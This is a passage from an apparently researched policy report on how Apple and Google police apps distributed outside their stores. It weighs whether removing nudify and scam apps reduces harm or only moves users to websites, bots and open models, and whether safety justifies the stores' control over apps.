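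### How Apple checks an app it doesn't sell

Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes how notarization, its reduced check on outside apps, works:

1. The developer, who must belong to the Apple Developer Program, turns on alternative distribution in their account. For a marketplace, they add a token that the marketplace gives them. To distribute from a website, they need Apple's authorisation.
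2. The developer submits the app. According to Apple's *Submit for Notarization*, they can ask for a check against the notarization rules alone or for a full review, which makes the app eligible for the App Store too.
3. Automated checks and human reviewers look for malware, serious bugs, "egregious fraud", misuse of private data and any promotion of physical harm. They also check that the app describes itself accurately and does what it promises.
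4. Apple encrypts and signs the approved app.
5. Before installing it, the user sees a sheet with the developer's name, a description, screenshots and the age rating.
6. During installation, the phone checks that nobody has tampered with the app and that it came from an authorised marketplace or website.
7. If Apple later finds that an installed app contains known malware, it stops the app from opening and blocks new installations.

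Apple knows who made every notarized app, and a person may have looked at the app. But notarization, like ordinary App Review, misses later changes on the developer's server. The phone's checks for tampering also miss them, because the app itself has not changed.

Apple also vets the marketplaces. A company that runs one must meet at least one of several conditions, such as a moderate credit score from the business data firm Dun & Bradstreet, venture funding from an established investor, a financial audit, or a $1 million letter of credit. The same rule applies to developers who want to offer apps from their own websites. A fraudster who sets up a new shell company every month would struggle to meet most of these conditions. But a million first-time installs in a year also qualifies, so the developer of a popular face-swapping app could meet the requirement without any check on how people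 use the app.

In 2026 Apple dropped its requirement that these companies be based or have a legal entity in the EU. It also planned for iOS 27.2 to let EU users install outside apps for up to 90 days while travelling elsewhere.

Apple earns less from apps distributed outside its store. In the EU, it takes 5% of an outside app's digital sales, compared with 26% for a large developer who uses Apple's payment system in the App Store. On a $10 pack of image credits, that is 50 cents instead of $2.60. Apple relies on developers to report sales made in outside apps.

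### Which rules a notarized app must follow

Apple's guidelines mark each rule that applies to notarization. The table shows how the rules most relevant to AI apps applied to notarization in the April 2026 text.

| Guideline | Subject | Applies to notarized apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.4 | pornography | no |
| 1.2 | filters, reporting and blocking for user content | no, apart from age limits in apps built around creators |
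| 1.1.6 | false information and trick features | yes |
| 2.3.1(a) | hidden, dormant or undocumented features | yes |
| 2.3.6 | honest answers to the age rating questions | yes |
| 3.2.1(viii) | licences for trading and investment apps | no |
| 4.1(b) | impersonating other apps or services | yes |
| 4.7.1 | content filters for chatbots and mini apps hosted inside an app | no |
| 5.1.2 | permission to use and share personal data | yes |
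| 5.6 | tricking or overcharging users | yes |

The marked rules have odd results for nudify apps. The disguised network that AI Forensics investigated, with its pet portraits and hidden templates, would break the rule on hidden features, but an app called "Undress Anyone" that openly undressed people in photos would not. Apple's metadata rules would still require a tame icon and screenshots, and the developer would have to answer the age rating questions honestly. Beyond that, no marked rule is written specifically about sexual images of adults. The marked rules do cover trick features, so they would treat a joke app that only pretends to see through clothes more strictly than one that generates the image.

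Apple's privacy rule might give it grounds to refuse notarization to server-based nudify apps. Under 5.1.2, an app may not use or transmit "someone's personal data" without that person's permission. A photo of an identifiable woman is personal data, and these apps transmit it without asking her. But the same reading would also prohibit sending a holiday photo with a stranger in it to any cloud photo editor. Apple would have to apply the rule only to the apps it wanted to stop, and the Commission could reasonably ask how that differed from a content rule.

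For scams, notarization keeps more of Apple's protections. Its rules forbid impersonation, such as copying Sora's name and logo, and tricking people into a $15-a-week subscription. Protection against fake trading apps is weaker. The App Store requires the financial institution itself to submit a trading app and hold the necessary licences, but that rule isn't marked as applying to notarization. Under a more general rule that is marked, apps in regulated fields need only come from a company that provides the service, not from an individual. O-PCOPRO, the fake AI trading app, had a company behind it, so the restriction on individuals would not have excluded it.

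Apple has sometimes refused notarization on grounds that are hard to find in its notarization rules. *Mini vMac for iOS Rejected via Notarization* (Tsai, 2024) reproduces Apple's reasons for rejecting an emulator of old Macintosh computers. Apple said the app encouraged people to run Mac software in breach of its licence and used Apple's trademarks in its name, subtitle and icon. Tsai thought that even if Apple was right, the app hadn't broken the notarization rules. In 2025 Apple also withdrew notarization from iTorrent, a file-sharing app available to Europeans through the marketplace AltStore PAL, and cited sanctions rules. Both decisions show that Apple can still keep an app off European iPhones, which is why critics suspect it of using safety arguments to serve its business.

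### What changed in October 2026

Apple extended one content rule beyond the App Store when it revised its guidelines on October 16, 2026. Apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children now lose their App Store listing and are also blocked from alternative distribution, as Rijo reported. The block is new, but Apple had already promised to tell the authorities about such apps, as Vránová (2026) noted in *Apple zpřísnil pravidla App Storu kvůli intimním deepfakům*.

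Apple can't easily justify this block as protecting the phone. Apple seems to assume that the DMA doesn't require it to allow an app that facilitates a serious crime, and the Commission seems unlikely to object.

The new rule could cover some nudify apps, but Apple's short wording allows both a broad and a narrow reading. If a face swapper will make a nude from a photo of a 15-year-old, Apple could say that the app facilitates the exploitation of children. On that broad reading, the rule would cover most of the unsafe apps in the academic audit, because an app with no general nudity filter is unlikely to have one just for children. The narrow reading covers apps made for abusing children and excludes photo editors that merely lack safeguards.

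Apple didn't extend its ban on alternative distribution to apps covered by its new language on non-consensual images of adults. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, mentioned the ban only for trafficking and child exploitation.

It is less clear whether guideline 2.5.19, the new rule against bait-and-switch apps, applies to notarized apps. Apple announced it as an App Store rule. According to Vránová, it also forbids developers from scrambling an app's code to conceal features. Unlike the older rule on hidden features, 2.5.19 as Vránová describes it does not mention blocking installation through alternative distribution as a penalty.

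The difference may not matter much in practice. The older rule already covers hidden features in notarized apps, and a developer whose account is closed can no longer have anything notarized, which shuts them out of the rival stores too. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, says Apple's fraud team used to issue these closures. In a post quoted by Tsai, he says App Review itself has issued them since about the middle of 2026 and that nobody outside it appears to check the evidence. If so, a reviewer's mistake can end a developer's business in every iPhone store.

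### Hot Tub

A pornography app was the first public test of notarization's limits. In February 2025, AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, a browser for adult videos from other websites, to iPhone users in the EU. Apple had notarized the app, and AltStore promoted it as the first porn app that Apple had approved.

Apple objected strongly to the word "approved". It said that it would never offer Hot Tub in the App Store, that such apps put users, especially children, at risk, and that the Commission's rules forced it to allow the app. Epic, which had given AltStore a grant, replied that the Epic store had never carried porn apps. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, pointed out that people could find plenty of pornography through the Reddit app in the App Store.

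Apple was largely right about its obligations. Watching a pornographic video doesn't endanger a phone's hardware or operating system, the ban in guideline 1.1.4 doesn't apply to notarized apps, and Hot Tub was openly a pornography app. To refuse the app, Apple would have needed to explain which exception in Article 6(4) it was using.

AltStore also had a point, because notarization involves human reviewers and Apple's signature, and a user who sees Apple's installation sheet may well conclude that Apple has vouched for the app. The sheet doesn't make clear that Apple checked the app for malware but did not judge whether it should exist.

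Hot Tub shows that Apple lets lawful adult content through, but it is limited evidence of how Apple would treat nudify apps. Pornography made by consenting adults is lawful in the EU, and Hot Tub's videos are not made from photos of people that users upload. If an app openly offered to undress strangers, Apple could argue that it was made for breaking the law.

If Apple did notarize such an app, the marketplace could still refuse to carry it. Under the Digital Services Act, even a small marketplace has to deal with reports of illegal content. The Act's yearly risk assessments apply only to very large platforms, so a small marketplace doesn't have to search for such content itself, and its operators largely decide how much to check. Epic's store mainly carries games, while AltStore PAL lets developers host their own apps and lets users add whichever sources they want.

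### Android's open door

To sideload an app on Android, a user downloads an installation file from a website or another store, allows installs from that source and taps through a warning. Google has no equivalent of Apple's notarization, so the app doesn't need Google's approval first.

Google relies heavily on its Play Protect scanner to police sideloaded apps, and since 2024 has used it to block some of them outright in a growing number of countries. It began in Singapore with apps that people download through a browser, messaging app or file manager and that ask for permissions fraudsters often abuse, such as reading text messages or controlling the screen. This should stop an app that steals bank codes. It is less likely to stop a nudify app, which needs access to photos and little else, or an app like O-PCOPRO, which only had to show its victims a web page.

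In August 2025 Google announced developer verification, which adds an identity check. Apps will install normally on certified Android phones, meaning those that come with Google's services, only if the developer has proved who they are. The rules are roughly these:

- Individuals give their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload an identity document. Organisations also need a business registration number and a verified website.
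- The developer registers each app's package name, the unique label that Android uses to identify it, and proves that they hold its signing key.
- A full account costs $25. Students and hobbyists can have a free account without showing identity documents, but can share their apps with no more than 20 devices.

The requirement took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google chose these countries because fraudulent apps had caused serious harm there, and it plans to extend the requirement to other countries from 2027.

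Google compared developer verification to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Verification doesn't include a review of what the app does, so a verified developer could distribute a nudify app from a website as easily as before. If the app broke English or Minnesota law, though, the authorities could ask Google for the developer's name. Determined criminals may register under someone else's name, as the operator of the disguised nudify network did when it bought ads on Facebook.

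### The route for experienced users

Google at first offered no general way around verification, apart from installing an app from a computer with developer tools. After months of complaints it added what it calls an advanced flow, which a user has to complete only once:

1. Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. Confirm that nobody is coaching them through the steps.
3. Restart the phone and unlock it again, which ends any phone call or remote session.
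4. Wait a day.
5. Return, confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and allow unverified apps for a week or indefinitely.

Each step is a sensible defence against a fraud in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and insists that they install an app at once. The one-day wait gives the victim time to ring the real bank. It does much less to stop someone who wants a nudify app, because nobody is deceiving or hurrying them. They would have to wait only once, and could then install whatever they liked.

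### What the critics of verification say

F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, objected most sharply to the plan. It has no user accounts, and it builds many of the apps itself from their public code and signs them. In September 2025 it said that the plan would end the project in its existing form, because it couldn't force volunteer developers to register with Google and had no right to claim their apps' names as its own. It considers code that anyone can inspect a better safeguard than a check of the developer's identity.

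Others object to the control the system gives Google. A developer who makes a tool for dissidents may have good reasons to stay anonymous, because a government that learns their identity from Google can go after them. Google could also cut off a developer everywhere on Android, including in stores that compete with its own. Groups in the Keep Android Open campaign say the advanced flow doesn't solve this, because most people will never complete it, so developers who refuse to register will lose almost all their potential users.

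Google replies that anonymity lets repeat offenders return with a new app the day after it removes a harmful one, and that having to use a real identity each time would slow them down. The disguised nudify network, with hundreds of disposable apps, illustrates the problem, but it operated inside the official stores, where developers already had accounts in somebody's name.

Researchers could measure fairly soon how well verification works by comparing the change in fraud from sideloaded apps in the four countries that have it with the change in neighbouring countries that don't.

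### How much more dangerous are apps from outside?

When Google announced verification, it said it had found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than in apps available through Google Play. The announcement gave no method, so the figure could refer to the number of malicious apps, the number of times people installed them or the number of phones affected. People now quote it as if a sideloaded app were 50 times as likely to be malicious, which the announcement didn't claim. Google also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it earns commission in Play and was then contesting a court order to open Android further to rival stores.

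An older Google figure is more useful because it gives the share of devices affected. In its security review for 2018, Google reported that 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play had a potentially harmful app, compared with 0.68% of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere, which is about eight times the rate. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between users, not from where they get apps, since people who look for pirated games take other risks too.

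*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), by Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge, is the best independent comparison of where Android users get unwanted apps. It uses a security company's records of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices from the summer of 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installs and 67% of the unwanted ones, a category that covers malware and milder nuisances such as aggressive adware. Alternative markets accounted for 5.7% of installs and just over 10% of the unwanted ones. These shares imply that an install from an alternative market was a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. Installs directly from websites were rare but even more likely to be unwanted.

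The study supports Google's view that Play is the safer source, though by a much smaller margin than 50 to 1. It also shows that a safer store can still account for most of the harm, since two-thirds of the unwanted installs came through Google Play because most installs did.

Google counted 13 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2024 and 27 million in 2025. The increase could mean that attackers doubled their output or that Google's scanner improved, and the totals don't show which.

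All these figures count only software that attacks or cheats the phone's owner, so a working nudify app would appear in the tables as harmless, whether it came from Google Play or a website.

### Who uses the other stores, and what has spread there

Few iPhone owners seem to use alternative marketplaces, although few public figures exist. Epic said that people had installed its mobile store 29 million times by the end of 2024, short of its target of 100 million, and that count includes Android phones worldwide as well as iPhones in the EU. Setapp Mobile, one of the first EU marketplaces, closed in February 2026, and its owner, MacPaw, blamed Apple's complicated and changing business terms. The simpler terms that Apple introduced in October 2026 may help the remaining marketplaces.

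No published investigation has documented a nudify app spreading through one of the iPhone marketplaces. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Tech Transparency Project and the academic teams searched Apple's and Google's own stores and would have missed an app in a European marketplace. The notarization rules would allow a face-swapping app with weak safeguards. The marketplaces' catalogues are small enough that someone could check them in an afternoon.

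Nudify developers also have little reason yet to use the European marketplaces. The official stores still let many of these apps in, while a European marketplace reaches a fraction of the audience and users have to install it first. If Apple and Google started to test the image apps in their stores properly, developers would have more reason to move, and a block that looked effective in the App Store might push some developers and customers into the marketplaces.

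Scam apps have already bypassed the App Store by older routes. In 2021 Sophos described a fraud it called CryptoRom, in which fraudsters met victims through dating apps and persuaded them to install fake cryptocurrency apps. They got these apps onto iPhones without App Review by misusing Apple's programme for companies' in-house apps, which the spyware Hermit later used too. One Bitcoin wallet linked to the scheme had received about $1.4 million. Later versions used TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps, which has a lighter review.

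Group-IB's 2024 research on fake trading apps describes one that continued to spread outside the App Store after Apple removed it. The operators sent victims to websites that offered the app directly, and iPhone users had to mark the developer as trusted in their settings before it would open. The fraudsters had already won their victims' confidence, so they could talk them through the extra steps. This is a single case, and nobody measured how many victims dropped out along the way, so it does not show how much Apple's removal achieved. The operators used channels that Apple already ran before any competition law required it to open the iPhone.

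## Nudify tools that need no app

Someone who can't find a nudify app in any official or alternative store can still use a nudify website, a bot inside a messaging service, or a free image model that runs on their own computer. The Reach premise therefore depends on how many of the people a store blocks switch to one of these.

### Websites

In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualized or pornographic picture. From December 2025 to March 2026, these sites drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest site drew over 9 million.

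That figure measures visitors rather than the number of fake nudes made. ISD included face swappers, clothes changers and photo editors that lacked safeguards, so some visitors came for ordinary edits. Anyone who tried three sites may be counted three times. The figure also leaves out all messaging bots and any sites that ISD's searches didn't find.

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 nudify websites in July 2024 as a new customer would, recording features, prices, payment methods and age checks. They found the sites through lists from campaign groups and articles ranking the top nudifiers. They uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to the operators, so their results describe what the sites advertised.

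Of the 20 sites, 18 advertised automatic undressing, one swapped faces, and one passed the photo to a human "expert" for $20. Nine offered to show the person in a sexual act, and 19 specialised in women. Ten mentioned the pictured person's consent in their terms of service, but only seven of those mentioned it where a user would see it before making a picture, and none of the 20 verified it.

The sites charged an average of 31 cents per image at their cheapest paid tier, with prices ranging from 6 cents to a dollar, excluding the human service. ISD's 2026 prices were similar, at 10 to 50 cents. Customers upload a photo and tap a button, which takes no more skill than using an app, so the main obstacle is payment. Eight of the 20 sites would produce a nude image for free, but they blurred or watermarked it until the customer paid.

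Less is known about the visitors. ISD reports that the sites' marketing often addresses men. It found that 52.5% of the 161 million visits to the ten biggest sites over three months were direct, meaning people typed the address or used a bookmark. This suggests that many visitors are regular users who don't need an app store or a search engine to find the tool.

### Messaging bots and open models

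A user sends a nudify bot a photo in a chat and gets an altered one back. Most of the bots that ISD examined on the messaging service Telegram accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's or Google's store. Apple and Google therefore process money that can pay for a fake nude, though presumably neither sees what a user spends the Stars on. They don't review the bot, because it runs inside an app they have already approved. To block it, they would have to pressure Telegram as a whole, which raises the same problem as removing Grok. ISD gives no count of the bots' users.

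Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the trained files, so anyone can download a model and run it at home. Mai and colleagues point out that a company running its own model can detect and block abusive requests, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it after they download it. Users can also combine the model with a LoRA, an add-on file, for the person they want to depict.

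The files are often free, but running them takes a suitable computer and some patience. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a popular image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a popular video model needs 24, which many users don't have.

Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake explicit pictures and videos from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Open models dominated, with the Stable Diffusion family accounting for 42% of the fully synthetic images and Wan for 67% of the videos. A small group of skilled volunteers kept the board going, and one of them made 780 items. The people who asked for pictures generally couldn't make them themselves, so someone without a suitable computer can sometimes still get pictures made with an open model.

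Hobbyists and casual customers seem to prefer different tools. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, 75% of requests for resources were for tools for making images independently, and 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative. Reddit users mostly promoted commercial products, 54 in all. An app store block would barely affect the 4chan hobbyists, while Reddit's customers are more like people who might download an app.

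### A formula for displacement

The effect of a store block on total use depends on three quantities:

Reduction in use = s × b × (1 − d)

Here *s* is the share of all use that goes through the stores, *b* is the share of that use the stores block, and *d* is the share of blocked users who switch to another source. Suppose people make 100 fake nudes, 40 of them with store apps (s = 0.4). If the stores block 70% of that use (b = 0.7), they block 28 pictures. If half the blocked users go elsewhere (d = 0.5), 14 of those pictures get made anyway and 14 don't, so total use falls by 14%.

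All the values in this table are illustrative.

| Case | s | b | d | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Nearly everyone switches | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Few people use store apps | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Children who rely on phone apps and give up easily | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 39% |

Use can't fall by more than *s*, however strict the stores are. The formula also assumes that people who switch make as many pictures as before, but someone who moves from a phone app to a home computer might make more, because each extra picture costs almost nothing.

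No one has published a measurement of any of the three quantities for nudify tools. The evidence on *s* conflicts, depending on which apps count. The disguised nudify apps on Google Play together had only about 350,000 downloads, while the websites had 40 million visitors a month. If those apps were typical, *s* would be tiny. But mainstream photo editors have billions of downloads, and they could produce more fake nudes than any website even if only a few of their users abuse them.

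Apple and Google each removed just over half of the apps on the Tech Transparency Project's January list, which is the closest figure for *b*. This is a share of apps rather than of use, and copies already on phones kept working.

Comparing website traffic before and after a clean-up of the stores would help estimate *d*. ISD noticed such a clean-up in 2026. In March, common search terms easily turned up nudify apps in both stores, but by June the same terms no longer did. A rise in visits to the 181 websites over those months, beyond their earlier trend, would suggest displacement, but ISD's published visitor figures stop in March. Any rise might also be small, because blander search terms still led to many such apps in October.

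### What happened after past closures

The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes. It shut down in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had cut it off.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other forums to see whether activity moved there. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in each section devoted to fakes without the closure. For each estimate, they built a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend before the closure.

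After the closure, activity in the fakes sections rose above these estimates. One forum averaged 737 extra posts and 111 extra newly active contributors a week. Another gained about 103 posts a week in its AI section, but its sections for celebrities and older kinds of fakes did not change significantly. A 4chan board gained about 3,300 posts a week, and 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts there were requests for fake explicit images.

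This is good evidence that the closure and the new law didn't reduce activity on the other forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 134 a week, so its users would have had to post far more than before to account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum. The rise on that forum also began in March, before either event. AI image tools were improving in 2025 too, which would have increased activity in the fakes sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison, so it could look like an effect of the closure.

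The study doesn't give a value for *d*, because nobody tracked where MrDeepfakes' users went or how many gave up. People who post on such forums are also unusually committed, so they may be more likely to switch than someone who downloads an app out of curiosity.

Other closures follow a similar pattern. MrDeepfakes itself launched about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a report that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another model host. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in talk of such tools on 4chan two months after Civitai's ban. They also quote an October 2025 Reddit thread in which users complained that a Telegram nudify bot had vanished, and someone replied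 with a referral link to another.

### Why removal may only move users

People blocked from getting nudify apps in app stores can use websites instead, which charge well under a dollar a picture, need no skill and are simple to find. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, October 2025) describes how people promote and sell nudify tools on search engines, adult forums, 4chan and X. According to Ding and colleagues, the study found that searches for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to a nudify tool within the first 20 results.

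The sites also pay people to recruit those users. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate schemes, and the ones that published their terms paid 25% to 50% of the revenue from each new customer. On Reddit, two-thirds of the people who mentioned a commercial nudify product also posted a referral link, which usually earns them free credits. When an app is removed, these recruiters can earn money or credits by referring its users to another product.

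Few nudify sites have age checks that would stop most children. UK law has required sites that host pornography to check ages robustly since July 2025, but of the 163 nudify sites ISD could open from the UK, only two did so. Another 61 had users click a button to say they were adults, and 100 had no age check.

### Why friction may still matter

The formula assumes that blocked users were already looking for a nudify tool, but some come to these apps through ordinary store searches and ads. A teenager who comes across an undressing template in an ordinary photo app might use it on impulse, but would not necessarily look for a website if it weren't there. For such users, *d* could be close to zero.

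Children might also give up because websites are harder to pay than store apps. The Tech Transparency Project's tests showed that a child can pay for a store app with a gift card. Of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues, 17 took cryptocurrency, five of those took nothing else, and only seven took credit cards. Payment may be less of an obstacle on Telegram, because a child may be able to buy Telegram Stars through an app store and spend them on a bot.

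Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using AI tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to a count that Medeiros and colleagues cite. They don't say how many of those pupils used apps from app stores, the figure that would best show how much a store block could protect children.

Some evidence suggests that people often give up when they meet an obstacle. On a 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 posts asking someone to make a picture, and used software that found responses to only 62 of them. The software misses some replies, so the true number is probably higher, but most people who asked there seem not to have received a picture. The researchers suspect that some of them then learned to make pictures themselves or turned to commercial tools.

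Requests to Grok also fell after xAI restricted it. ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 to April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some of the drop may have happened because a fad was ending, since news coverage peaked at about the same time. ISD couldn't see whether people had moved to other tools.

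A nudify company's own policies can also reduce its growth. Mentions of the most promoted product on Reddit collapsed in October 2025, after its operator reserved the right to cancel users' free credits. Some users moved to other products, but the drop in mentions shows a fall in promotion, not necessarily in use.

Removing nudify apps from app stores probably has a modest effect on total use and a larger one on impulsive users and children. The second effect is less certain, because the closures researchers have studied mostly involved committed adults.

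### Other places to intervene

Ding and colleagues mapped 11 kinds of technology that people use to make, spread and profit from fake nudes. These include app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, payment processors, web hosts and platforms that host AI models. The researchers note that more study is needed on how acting against one kind affects the others.

Search engines can lead many people to nudify sites they don't yet know by name. Ordinary search results brought 25% of visits to the ten biggest sites in ISD's study. Links from other websites brought 16%, and some of those links were presumably in articles ranking the best tools, which also appeared high in search results. A crude block on search terms for these tools would also hide news reports and advice for victims, because they use the same words.

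Display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten sites but mattered much more to the disguised apps advertised on Meta's platforms. An advertising company can refuse an ad without removing anyone's website, so the risk to lawful uses is small.

Payment companies have succeeded against spam. Gibson and colleagues describe earlier research that traced a spam network's profits to three banks and helped stop the network. Nudify sites are harder to cut off because most accept cryptocurrency. In its closer study of 28 sites, ISD found that operators routed even card payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller.

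Web hosts and sign-in services cover the most nudify sites. An Indicator audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify websites, and that 53 let users sign in with Google. A host can take a site offline at once by dropping it, as MrDeepfakes' provider apparently did, but the operator may find another host. Losing Google sign-in would be only a nuisance, because customers could usually register by email, and four of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied needed no account.

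Model hosts can affect hobbyists and the many websites that say they build on open models, but they have to act early. Cui and colleagues found that 99% of the explicit add-on models shared on a 4chan board came through a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

| Control point | Reach | Ability to detect | Risk to lawful uses |
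|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | phone apps only | high if they test apps | moderate, mainly for photo editors |
| Search engines | a quarter of visits to the ten biggest sites | high for obvious terms | moderate, mainly for news and advice |
| Advertising platforms | 3% of visits to those sites, but vital to disguised apps | good if they follow each ad | low |
| Payment firms | up to 15 of 20 sites | weak where intermediaries hide the seller | moderate, mainly for lawful adult businesses |
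| Web hosts | two companies serve 62 of 85 sites | good, since they can open the site | high for sites with many uses |
| Sign-in services | Google serves 53 of 85 sites | good, since they know which sites use them | low |
| Model hosts | home users and some websites | good for openly labelled models | moderate, mainly for artists and researchers |

The ratings for detection and risk are judgments, and nobody has measured either across all seven.

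Campaigners and researchers disagree about how much lawful use nudify tools have. In *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse imagery, and other child protection groups called for a universal ban on the tools, which they said have "no positive use case". Gibson and colleagues leave room for adults to alter pictures of themselves if a site can verify consent. None of the 20 sites they studied verified consent, so the disagreement makes little difference to dedicated nudify websites today. It matters more for general image editors, which share hosts, payment companies and model suppliers with those websites.

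An app store block could also be more effective if other control points, such as search engines and sign-in services, made websites harder to find and use. Fewer blocked app users would then switch to websites. In the illustrative example, if the share who switch (*d*) fell from 0.5 to 0.25, use would fall by 21% instead of 14%.

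## Whether safety justifies the stores' power over apps

Apple and Google can keep a nudify app off most phones only because they can keep off almost any app they choose. They apply the same rules, reviewers and removal tools to business rivals, political apps and apps that governments dislike. The Acceptable cost premise therefore depends on whether safety justifies all of that power, including uses unrelated to fake nudes.

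### The companies' safety argument

Apple set out a full version of the argument in March 2024, when EU law first made it allow other companies' stores on the iPhone. The reasoning in Apple's *Complying with the Digital Markets Act* (2024) has three steps:

1. Central review prevents harm. Apple says iPhones have never suffered a widespread consumer malware attack, and it gives much of the credit to having a single trusted source for apps.
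2. Other distributors would protect users less. Running a store safely takes money and constant monitoring, and Apple can't see the user reviews and complaints that rival stores receive.
3. Limits on other distributors therefore protect users. Apple defends both notarization and its financial conditions for marketplaces in this way.

The first step is strongest for malware, but even there the clean record doesn't show how much App Review contributed, because the iPhone's operating system also restricts what any app can do. The first step is weaker for nudify apps. Outside researchers found dozens of them in the App Store while Apple had full control of it in most of the world. Central review gave Apple the means to stop these apps, but Apple rarely tested for them.

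Android data give a rough test of the second step. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge found that installs from alternative markets were a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as installs from Google Play. If all the alternative-market installs had come from Google Play, at its lower rate, unwanted installs would have fallen by only about 6%. But if half of Play's installs had moved to the alternative markets, at the higher rate there, unwanted installs would have risen by more than 40%. Apple's worry is therefore exaggerated unless many people leave the official store. Both figures hold only if the difference comes from the markets and not from the people who use them.

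The third step also requires evidence that a milder limit wouldn't work nearly as well. Apple's changes to its financial conditions cast doubt on whether those conditions needed to be so strict. To open an iPhone marketplace in the EU in 2025, a company needed either a €1 million letter of credit, or two years' membership of Apple's developer programme and an app with a million installs in a year. Apple now also accepts a moderate credit score or a financial audit. Either the original conditions were stricter than safety required, or Apple has since accepted more risk.

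### What American courts found

Epic Games forced Apple to defend the argument that safety justifies its control over apps at a trial in May 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers distinguished malware from fraud. The iPhone's operating system provides much of the protection against malware, because it confines each app to its own data. Human review matters more against fraud, such as an app that tricks people into handing over a password. The judge accepted that letting people install apps from anywhere would probably make iPhones less safe.

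The judge was sceptical of some of Apple's evidence, though. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that the Mac, whose owners can install apps from anywhere, had an unacceptable amount of malware. Federighi had earlier said that he had no data comparing malware in checked Mac apps and iPhone apps, and she suggested that he was stretching the truth. Epic also produced a message in which the head of an Apple fraud team likened App Review's defences to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight".

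Apple won on this issue largely because, once it had shown that its restrictions brought a real benefit, Epic had to prove that a less restrictive system would work virtually as well without costing much more. Epic proposed the notarization Apple already used on the Mac, plus human review. The judge and, in 2023, the appeals court found that Epic hadn't worked out the proposal in enough detail, including how Apple would be paid.

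In Europe, Apple has since built a system much like Epic's alternative, including a commission, so the alternative is feasible. Apple wrote in 2024 that notarization on the Mac had "worked well", which is hard to reconcile with Federighi's testimony. To find out whether the alternative is nearly as safe, researchers would need to compare fraud and malware on European iPhones before and after March 2024.

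The same judge later found that Apple had used the language of safety to protect its revenue. In 2021 she had ordered Apple to let developers link to their own websites. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27% on the resulting purchases and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. She held Apple in contempt in April 2025. The evidence included a message in which an employee recommended the words "external website" because they sounded "scary". A warning about leaving the store may be good advice, but Apple also earned more when users followed it.

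In Epic's separate case against Google, Judge James Donato's 2024 order let Google screen rival stores and their apps for security problems and for illegal or unsuitable content. Google's checks had to be comparable to those in Google Play, and if a rival challenged a check, Google had to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The order accepted that screening protects people, but it did not let Google decide by itself how much screening was needed.

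### The European Commission's narrower view

The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the company to justify any limit it imposes to protect the phone's "integrity".

In March 2025, the Commission defined integrity narrowly in a decision on how Apple must let other companies' products work with the iPhone. The word covers whether the system works correctly and is free from tampering the user hasn't authorised, but not broader concerns about privacy, safety or trust (Article 19 and GFF, 2025, *Apple's Business Terms Restrict the Ability of Business and End Users*). Article 19 is a British charity that defends free expression, and GFF (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte) is a German civil rights group.

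The two groups apply the same definition to app installation. The decision dealt with a different paragraph of the Act, so this is an inference, but both paragraphs use the same word. If the groups are right, the definition supports the narrow reading of Article 6(4), which leaves out harmful content.

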